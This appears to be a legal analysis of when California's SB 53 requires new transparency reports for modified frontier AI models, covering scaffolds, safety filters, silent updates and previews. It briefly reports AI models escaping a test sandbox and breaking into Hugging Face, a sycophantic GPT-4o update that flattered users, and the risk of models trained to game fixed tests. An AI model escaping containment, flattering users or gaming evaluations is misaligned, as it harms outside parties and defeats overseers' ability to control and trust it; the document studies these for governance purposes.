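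Under SB 53, whether a developer published a report on a specialised version of a model is a separate question from whether it kept its safety commitments before release, so a developer can publish a card and still be accused of a violation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, particularly in judging the model's ability to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and said it relied on proxy tests and internal experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the framework's criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

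### What an addendum must contain

Under subdivision (c)(3), as Public.Law reproduces it, a developer can publish a short addendum for a modified model instead of a full new system card. The addendum must contain the seven basic items and, for a large developer, the four summaries in (c)(2).

The summaries must concern "the frontier model" that the developer is releasing, which here means the modified version. For the example of a model retrained in June to be much better at programming, an adequate addendum might provide this:

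- **Assessments:** The developer repeated its tests of hacking and automated AI research. It relied on its March results for biology, because a short check found no improvement there.
- **Results:** The June version solved 45% of the hacking tasks, up from 20% in March, and remained below the developer's threshold for dangerous capability.
- **Outside evaluators:** One outside group tested the March version. None tested the June version.
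- **Other steps:** The developer reviewed its existing safeguards, as its framework required, and extended its monitoring to long programming sessions.

This would fit on a page. It reuses old results but says which version each result describes and why the developer thinks an old result still holds. Without those details, a reader could mistake the March biology tests for tests of the June model. Omitting them could therefore violate SB 53's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

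It is less certain whether an addendum can supply some of the summaries by linking to an earlier card. The statute requires a report "containing" the basic items and requires a large developer to "include" the summaries in it. An appendix inside the original card, such as the one OpenAI added for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, meets that wording most easily because everything is in one document. A separate addendum that reproduces the key results and links to the details should also satisfy it. A bare statement that "the March assessment still applies" probably isn't enough, since it gives no results and leaves unclear whether anyone tested the new version.

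A developer has to publish the required information by the time it releases the model. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, the day it released the model. If a developer released a substantially modified version on a Monday and added a perfect appendix on the Friday, it would have been out of compliance for four days. Correcting published results later is different from publishing late. OpenAI revised some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding a misconfigured test, and recorded the revision in a public change log. SB 53 doesn't require a change log, but without one a reader couldn't tell a corrected result from a result for a different version of the model.

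## Do new scaffolds, tools or safeguards make a model "substantially modified"?

A developer can greatly change a product without retraining the model inside it. Suppose the company in the March example never changes the weights again, but in June it gives customers a scaffold that lets the model run programs, browse the internet and spend ten hours on one task. Customers who used to ask the model for pieces of code can now assign it whole software projects.

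Whether SB 53 requires a new transparency report for the June release depends first on whether the company has "modified" the model at all. It hasn't if "model" means only the trained weights, but it has if the term covers the whole working system, in which case the company must then decide whether the change is substantial.

| Change with the same weights | Report due if "model" means the weights? | Report due if "model" means the system? |
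|---|---|---|
| A scaffold with memory for long tasks | No | Yes, if abilities improve considerably |
| Access to tools, such as running programs | No | Usually |
| A new setting that allows much more computation per answer | No | Yes, if abilities improve considerably |
| A system prompt that asks for shorter answers | No | No |
| Removal of a filter that blocks requests about pathogens | No | Yes |

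The text favours the weights reading, but the opposing case is serious, especially for safety filters.

### Is the "model" only the weights?

The definitions in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) support arguments on both sides. The company's best argument is that adding a scaffold, or a filter that runs as a separate program, combines the model with other software and does not modify it. The definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If combining a model with other software were already a way of modifying it, the last phrase would be redundant, and courts try to avoid reading statutes that way.

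The definition of a frontier model also helps the company, because it depends on training computation. The rule for counting that computation lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both kinds of training. The legislature also left out SB 1047's broad definition of a post-training modification, which expressly included access to tools.

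The opposing case starts with SB 53's definition of an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that "varies in its level of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The June scaffold makes the model more autonomous and gives its outputs more influence over those environments. SB 53 also uses a separate term, "model weight", in its provisions on theft and tampering. The legislature could have used that term in the release rule if it had meant only the weights.

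However, the word "system" is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a frontier model must also have been trained on a broad data set, and web browsers and a filter's list of blocked words are not trained that way.

A better argument for the system reading is what the report must contain. A large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework, which has to cover mitigations. Many mitigations don't change the weights. Of the three safeguards against misuse that xAI (2026) lists, safety training changes the weights, but system prompts and filters don't. Google's examples include monitoring, account moderation and checks on users' identity. If a report on "the frontier model" has to describe such measures, the legislature arguably saw them as part of what it was regulating.

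The company can answer that the contents of a report don't determine when one is due. The report must also include the developer's web address, and changing that address plainly doesn't modify the model. This reading of the text is sound, but it fits poorly with the act's purpose, since the filters are often the reason a developer considers a dangerous model safe enough to sell.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This wording again treats the other software as separate from the model, but harm from the combination still counts when the model did contribute materially. A large developer therefore has no good reason to leave scaffolds out of its risk assessments, even if adding one later doesn't modify the model.

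The instruction to construe the act liberally supports reading "model" to include the whole system, but probably not enough to overcome a definition that lists modification and combination separately. A court might still consider how the developer supplies the software. If customers can get the model only inside an integrated product, "a substantially modified version" is a fairly natural description of that product after a large upgrade, but the description is hard to defend if the developer sells a separate tool that calls an unchanged model.

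### How much a scaffold can change

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much may depend on this question. A model gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize tests models on its benchmark in two ways, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted setup uses features that the model's developer designed for it, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same weights got different scores with different scaffolding.

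| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the same scores and Gemini's.

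The move from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra raised the standard score by 7.6 points, while changing the setup around GPT-6.2 Astra raised it by 29.7. OpenAI published a full system card for the new model, but under the weights reading, a developer could give customers the larger improvement without publishing anything. One benchmark can't measure everything that changed between the two models, and the adapted scores are too close to the maximum to show any difference between the models.

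OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains where such gains come from. After each move, the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

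Extra computation per answer can matter just as much, but its effect depends on the scaffold. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, including none. A developer that tested a new reasoning setting with a poor scaffold could therefore badly misjudge its effect with a good one.

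Tools add another kind of ability. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run programs. In a maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is close to the system reading of SB 53.

Someone other than the developer can build the scaffold. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software and 30.16% without it. The gap may be partly due to different sets of games. Even under the system reading, Anthropic would owe no report for someone else's scaffold. The release rule can't cover every gain of this kind, so the first assessment has to allow for them.

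These comparisons also help developers argue that a better scaffold doesn't modify a model if it only reveals abilities the model already had. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the low score came from a test that was weaker than the product. It concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the scaffold. But OpenAI also observed that tests "rarely measure models in isolation". The results in a transparency report reflect both the weights and the software the testers used, and a reader who knows only the model's name can't separate the two.

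### Evidence closer to catastrophic risk

The puzzle games test exploration, memory and planning over many steps, which a long attack on a computer network also requires. A similar effect in hacking is therefore plausible, but this overlap doesn't show how large the effect would be. Winning the games isn't dangerous, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world.

xAI is direct about the danger. It says that frontier models in "agentic harnesses", its term for such scaffolds, can already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, developing exploits and running a campaign. It gives no scores for the same model with and without a scaffold, so this is the judgement of an informed company and not a measurement.

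Other developers also consider tools when they define dangerous capabilities. The highest cyberattack tier in OpenAI's framework includes "a tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model can also reach the framework's highest tier for biological weapons if it can carry out the whole process of making a dangerous agent once connected to tools and equipment. Google expects any great acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

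### Does a thorough first assessment cover later scaffolds?

Developers can reasonably argue that if the March assessment already tested the model with the best tools available, a scaffold released in June shouldn't reveal anything new, and another report would only repeat the first.

Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if it solves at least 70% of the tasks on a hacking test. In March it sells the model without tools, and the model solves 20%. The developer's staff also tested the model with a strong scaffold, and the March report gives that result, 50%. In June customers get a scaffold that raises the score to 45%. The product has improved greatly, but the March report already included a higher score. In September a better scaffold raises the score to 75%. The March report is now wrong on its most important point, that the model is below the danger threshold.

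The reply therefore holds when the original tests used software at least as powerful as what customers later receive. It can also hold when the developer has already assumed the worst. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule that out. If the developer in the example had done that in March and added the corresponding safeguards, the September scaffold would have been much less of a surprise.

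Google's framework comes closest to supporting the reply. Google seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that its tests cover the systems people will probably build with a model. This is the right aim, but Google has to predict what those systems will be, and it promises only to "seek" to do this. Google also ties its checks for changed capabilities to the end of a post-training run, so a new scaffold alone wouldn't trigger a check.

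OpenAI is more cautious about one-time capability tests, which it treats as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds keep improving. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that later scaffolds change nothing. OpenAI adds safety margins to allow for the uncertainty, so the claim is reasonable for small improvements but not for gains like those on ARC-AGI-3.

A new type of tool is a harder case than a better version of an old one. A developer might test a model thoroughly with a web browser and a programming environment, then connect it to automated laboratory equipment a year later. The earlier scores would be weak evidence of whether the model can now run an experiment from start to finish.

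Even when the reply is correct, the public may not be able to tell, because SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results but doesn't expressly require a description of the scaffold. One sentence, such as "We tested the model with internet access, a programming environment and up to ten hours per task," would be enough for readers to judge whether a later product went beyond the tests. Smaller frontier developers can't rely on the reply in the same way, because their reports don't have to describe any risk assessment.

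### System prompts and safety filters

Testing a model with strong scaffolds shows what it can do, but not whether it will still be safe after the developer removes a safeguard. For example, a developer might conclude that its model could help make a biological weapon, but accept the risk because a filter blocks such requests. If the developer later removes the filter, the capability results remain accurate, but it no longer has that reason to accept the risk.

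Under the weights reading, the developer still would not have to publish a new report, because the filter is separate software. This is the reading's least attractive result, because the public document would describe a filter that customers' requests no longer pass through. A court that wanted to give effect to the act's purpose would find this the best case for treating the model as a system.

A developer that relies on the weights reading also has to be careful about its old report. If the report still says that a filter blocks requests about pathogens after the developer has removed that filter, the statement is false. The developer could argue that the report described the model on its release date, but that defence is better for a dated test result than for a present-tense promise on a live web page. Such a promise might breach SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements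 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

Loosening a filter for a few customers is different from removing it for everyone. Every transparency report must list "generally applicable restrictions" on a model's use. If a developer switches off its biology filter for ten approved vaccine laboratories, the general restriction remains. The exemption could still matter to the risk assessment, but it hardly makes the model sold to everyone else a modified version.

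The case for the weights reading is even stronger for system prompts than for filters. SB 53 says an AI model works out its outputs "from the input it receives", and a system prompt is part of that input. Most edits to system prompts are also trivial. But xAI uses system prompts to enforce its basic refusal policy, so deleting a few lines could make a model answer requests it used to decline. Under the system reading, the developer would have to test an edit's effect rather than judge it by the number of words changed.

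OpenAI's framework suggests a practical way to handle such changes. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might no longer hold. A developer could list the removal or serious weakening of a named safeguard among those conditions and publish an addendum whenever one occurred. The developer would then not need to decide whether a filter is part of the model.

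## What if a deployed model changes without announcement?

A developer can make any of the changes described so far without telling its customers. Suppose the company in the March example replaces the old checkpoint with its retrained June version overnight, keeps the old name and says nothing. Customers might notice that the model is better at programming, but they would have no document to confirm it.

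### How a model changes under a constant name

Programs that use a model over the internet request it by name through an API, the interface that lets one piece of software use another. Some names are aliases, which point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, deepseek-chat from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months, during which a customer's program could have kept requesting the same name.

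Developers also offer fixed versions, often with a date in the name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A programmer who picks one should keep getting the same model until the developer retires it. Chatbot users usually see only the name of the model family, and sometimes not even that. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that in November 2026 Google stopped showing which Gemini model answers questions in AI Mode, its AI search feature.

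Pointing an alias at a different version doesn't modify any model. If both versions already have transparency reports, switching between them creates no new obligations for the developer. If the alias moves to a version that customers have never had, the developer has to decide whether that version is a new or substantially modified model, as it would for any other release.

Routing can also change which model answers under a given name. A router sends each request to one of several models, sometimes not the one the customer chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that automated monitors send some suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI was adding notices telling users when this happened, and the request logs show which model answered. By contrast, SpaceXAI, the current trading name of xAI, writes in its Grok 4.6 card, "We never silently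 downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." Routing between two models that both have reports requires no new report, because neither model has changed.

If a developer rolls out a new version gradually, to 1% of customers on Monday and everyone on Friday, the report is due on Monday, because the Monday customers are already third parties using the model. An A/B test, in which the developer gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, looks much the same from outside. SB 53 exempts releases whose primary purpose is evaluation, so a genuine A/B test probably needs no report, but the exemption becomes harder to claim the longer the test runs and the more customers it includes.

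Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently when the developer changes the software that runs it. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes a faulty upgrade in August 2025 that made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. Willison also notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

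### No exception, and no duty to keep a log

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, whether or not it announces the change, renames the model or considers the update routine. The company that swapped checkpoints overnight in June therefore had to publish a report by that night. Because the report must appear "clearly and conspicuously", a developer can't lawfully deploy a substantially modified model without any public notice.

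SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce changes that fall short of a substantial modification, list them in a public log or record why it considered them minor.

When a company publishes no report, outsiders may not know whether its model has changed, and they can't argue that a change was substantial until they discover it. A published report must include the model's release date but not an exact version identifier, so a reader often can't tell whether it describes the version now in use.

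### What outsiders can learn from developers' documents

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour for users but isn't publicly disclosed. The change may be to the model's weights, to the surrounding system (such as prompts, filters or routing), or to which version a particular product serves. For example, a chatbot and an API may use different versions under the same name.

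The researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, about practices such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock, on four separate questions. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence, including archived pages from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the two looked for counterexamples.

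The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, and Meta scored lowest with 8. The individual answers are more useful for SB 53 than the totals.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses version names or dates in its API | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
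| Publishes which fixed version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| States which dated version its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |

Only three or four companies (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing versions behaved. The logs mostly covered launches and prices.

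Safety scores can be hard to trace to a specific version of a model, even a well-documented one. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it doesn't identify which of the dated versions in OpenAI's API produced them. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

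The same model can also differ between sellers. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't, so a customer can't tell whether the two services run it at the same precision.

The study measured disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how often it changes its models without announcement. One person did the scoring, and the co-author's check did not include independent rescoring, so consistent mistakes could have gone unnoticed. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026, before OpenAI published its separate card for the August update to GPT-5.6. The sample follows the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI, so some of the nine companies may not be frontier developers under SB 53. Still, the finding that nobody could trace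 an API response to a published evaluation is hard to dismiss, because the two researchers searched specifically for an exception.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty. They designed these with European law in mind. The last column of the table compares the triggers with SB 53.

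| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full | A new report, on the most defensible reading |
| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation | Nothing, unless behaviour has changed considerably |
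| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, computation per answer or similar parts | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed period | Nothing, if "model" means only the weights |

The capability trigger covers weakened refusals, which Google's two-part test leaves out. The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows when it has edited a system prompt and needn't decide whether the edit was important, but it would produce many trivial log entries. The drift trigger takes more work, but it could catch a change in behaviour that the developer didn't intend.

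The proposal doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how large a change must be to set off the capability or drift trigger. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers could train their models to keep getting similar results on the chosen tests while changing in other ways. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

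### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of an unannounced change came before SB 53. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a noticeably more sycophantic one, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, all under the same name.

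The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update.

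The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it "expected this to be a fairly subtle update", and promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

If SB 53 had been in force and GPT-4o's training had passed the threshold, there would have been a good argument that OpenAI owed a report, because the update considerably changed how the model behaved. OpenAI could have answered that its tests gave it no reason to expect this. SB 53 excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a missing report. A court might still hesitate to blame a company for not reporting a change it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, although the testers' doubts would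 have weakened that defence.

A report might not have helped users much anyway, because its risk summaries would have covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not flattery. OpenAI probably would not have needed another report to restore the earlier version, because that version was an existing model. This is sensible, since a company should be able to withdraw a bad update quickly.

### Claude Code in 2026

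A more recent case involved changes to a product rather than to a model's weights. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April. Fortune (2026) later quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

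Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
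- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic explained the reduced reasoning in a message inside the product, but its account mentions no similar notice for the other two changes.

None of the changes altered the weights, and customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. If "model" means only the weights, SB 53 therefore required no report. Even under the broader reading, the need for a report is debatable, because the product had become less capable and one of the changes had not worked as Anthropic intended.

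Outsiders in this case could see that something was wrong, but they could hardly have worked out what. Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own tests at first, and its engineers took more than a week to find the bug's cause. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline.

### When small updates add up

Many small updates can change a model as much as a single large one. Suppose a developer considers a 10-point gain on a hacking test substantial, and each update adds 4 points. The developer last assessed and reported on the model in March.

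| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| March release | 40 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 52 | 4 | 12 |

The third update counts if it is compared with the March version, but no update ever counts if each is compared only with the version before it, even if the score eventually reaches 100. Google uses the safer comparison, with the last version it fully assessed.

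SB 53 refers to a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model" without specifying which one, so the comparison isn't limited to the version immediately before. Update 3 is a modified version of both update 2 and the March model, and 12 points is a substantial change to the March model.

A developer might object that the March model stopped being an "existing" model when update 1 replaced it. That argument fails if customers can still choose the March version by its dated name. The argument is a little stronger if the developer has withdrawn that version, but accepting it would let a company escape the rule by retiring old versions faster. The company could also divide a 12-point improvement into three releases a week apart and publish nothing. A court that construes SB 53 liberally, as the act instructs, would probably reject both results.

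The best baseline is the last version with a public transparency report, rather than the last version the developer assessed. Suppose the developer fully assesses update 2 but publishes nothing. Updates 3 and 4 score only 4 and 8 points higher than update 2, so if changes are measured from that assessment, the next version to count is update 5. That version scores 60, while the public report still describes a model that scores 40. If changes were measured from the last public report, the developer would have had to publish a new one at update 3.

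This baseline wouldn't require a report for every update. After a report on update 3, the comparison would start again from 52 points, and the next report would be due at update 6. The developer would only have to keep the test results used for its last report and compare new versions with them.

The longer comparison is also more reliable statistically. If a model solves about half of 400 randomly chosen tasks, its score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points from chance alone, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A developer could easily mistake a real gain of 4 points for noise, but a gain of 12 points is more than three times the standard error.

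Small changes can also add up across different abilities. A series of updates might make a model slightly better at hacking, slightly less likely to refuse and able to work alone for slightly longer, without reaching a threshold on any one test. Together, these changes could greatly help someone planning a cyberattack. As the GPT-4o update showed, changes that look harmless separately can cause problems together, so the developer needs to test the finished version as a whole.

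### How outsiders detect changes

Users are often the first to notice a change, but their reports are unreliable. Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Ordinary users are also most likely to notice changes in tone, speed or everyday usefulness. Few would notice that a model had become better at planning a cyberattack or less likely to refuse requests about pathogens, which are the changes that matter most under SB 53.

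*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more systematic way to detect changes. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and some APIs return the logarithms of a few of these probabilities with each answer. The method sends a model the same prompt repeatedly and checks whether these values shift. They vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method uses simple statistics to separate a real shift from ordinary variation. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that many APIs don't return these probabilities.

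*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes from the model's ordinary output alone. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter how often it gives each answer. A monitor can send these prompts regularly and compare the answers over time. In the paper's tests, the method cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that relies on output alone.

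These tests are good at detecting changes but often can't show whether a change matters. They would detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would rarely be a substantial modification on any plausible reading of the term. New hardware or serving software can also shift a model's output without changing its weights. Monitoring through the API may miss a change that affects only the chatbot, or one that hasn't yet reached the account used for monitoring.

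To judge whether a change is substantial, an outsider would have to test the new version's abilities and refusals and compare the results with the old version's. That may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old version and nobody saved its test results. Contracts can also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so, though only Cohere's ban it expressly. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, so the count probably overstates how many would stop an academic researcher. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

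Developers could at least make clear whether a model has changed by labeling each deployed version with a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes whenever they do. Replicate, one of the hosting services in the study, does this. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights needed to compute the hash, so they would have to trust the developer or an outside inspector to confirm that it matched the model in use.

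## How much room is left to avoid a new report, and what limits it?

A developer that wants to release a stronger model without an informative new transparency report has several openings under SB 53:

- It can keep the model's training computation at or below 10^26 operations.
- It can write a narrow criterion for "substantially modified" into its framework.
- It can argue that a round of post-training hasn't changed the model considerably.
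- It can leave the weights alone and improve the scaffold.
- It can divide a large improvement into small updates and compare each with the one before.
- It can restrict who gets the model and argue that it hasn't deployed it.
- It can publish a report that covers every required topic and tells readers almost nothing.

No public evidence shows that a developer has used any of these to withhold a report that SB 53 required. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, but nothing suggests that Anthropic kept them below the threshold to avoid the law.

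### When does giving someone a model count as deploying it?

Under section 22757.11(e), which AGORA reproduces, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. One third party is enough, and the model doesn't have to be on public sale.

The act doesn't define "third party". A company's own employees plainly aren't third parties. Contractors who use the model for the company's work are harder to classify, and so are subsidiaries. The act defines "affiliate" for the revenue test but doesn't mention affiliates in the definition of "deploy", so a developer could argue either way about whether a sister company is a third party.

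A developer can also profit from a model without deploying it. If its engineers use a new model to write an accounting program and the developer then sells the program, no transparency report is due, because customers never use the model. But if the program sends customers' questions to the model, they are using the model and the developer has deployed it.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements, leaving only the confidential summaries that developers send to Cal OES. Those summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act.

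An incident in July 2026 showed that an undeployed model can still affect outsiders. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, when the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. SB 53 required no transparency report for the unreleased model, because OpenAI hadn't made it available to anyone. The break-in didn't change that, because it didn't give Hugging Face use of the model.

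OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap by extending the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and making developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal is about monitoring and security, so it wouldn't necessarily require a public report on each internal model.

### Testers, previews and selected customers

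SB 53 exempts a release "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception is sensible because, without it, a developer would have to publish its risk summaries before outside experts could help produce them.

The word "primary" is hard to apply because most early releases have more than one purpose. A bank that gets early access may use the model in its daily work and report faults to the developer, and the developer may want both the bank's money and its feedback. SB 53 doesn't specify whose purpose counts, but the exception describes why the developer makes the model available, so the developer's purpose probably matters most. How recipients use the model would then be good evidence of that purpose.

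| Release | Main purpose | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside laboratory tests the model for biological risks | Evaluation | No |
| Contractors write training examples and rate the model's answers | Development | No |
| Twenty companies try set tasks for two weeks and report faults | Evaluation | Probably not |
| The same companies use the model in their daily work for six months | Ordinary use | Yes |
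| Any subscriber can choose a version labelled "preview" | Ordinary use | Yes |
| Fifty banks use a restricted model to find flaws in their own software | Ordinary use | Yes |

In the last case, the banks are using the model to evaluate their software. The developer might answer that it is studying how the model behaves before a wider release, and that may well be true. But developers learn something from nearly every commercial release, because customers complain, rate answers and find new uses. If collecting feedback were enough to make evaluation the primary purpose, the exception would cover almost every release and leave the release rule with almost no effect.

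OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the full model in July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Calling the June release a preview doesn't determine whether OpenAI had deployed the model. If the June users mainly tested it and gave feedback, no report was due until July. If they used it for their own work, and the model was above the computation threshold, a report was due in June, however few users there were. OpenAI published system cards for both the preview and the full model, so it didn't use the exception to avoid publishing anything about the preview.

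A developer must also tell the public that a model exists even if only ten companies can buy it, because the report has to appear on the developer's website and give the release date and intended uses. The developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it would struggle to justify redacting the whole report.

Under Section 5, SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract to supply a modified model to the military forbade any public mention of the model, the developer would have a good argument for publishing nothing. It would have a much weaker argument if the contract had only an ordinary confidentiality clause that left room for a redacted report.

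### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Before SB 53, a developer could release a leading model and publish its safety document later. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later.

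At the White House in 2023, Google and other companies had pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. None of these commitments set a deadline for the reports, at least as Nolan and Kahn describe them, and none carried a fine. OpenAI had also published its system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool.

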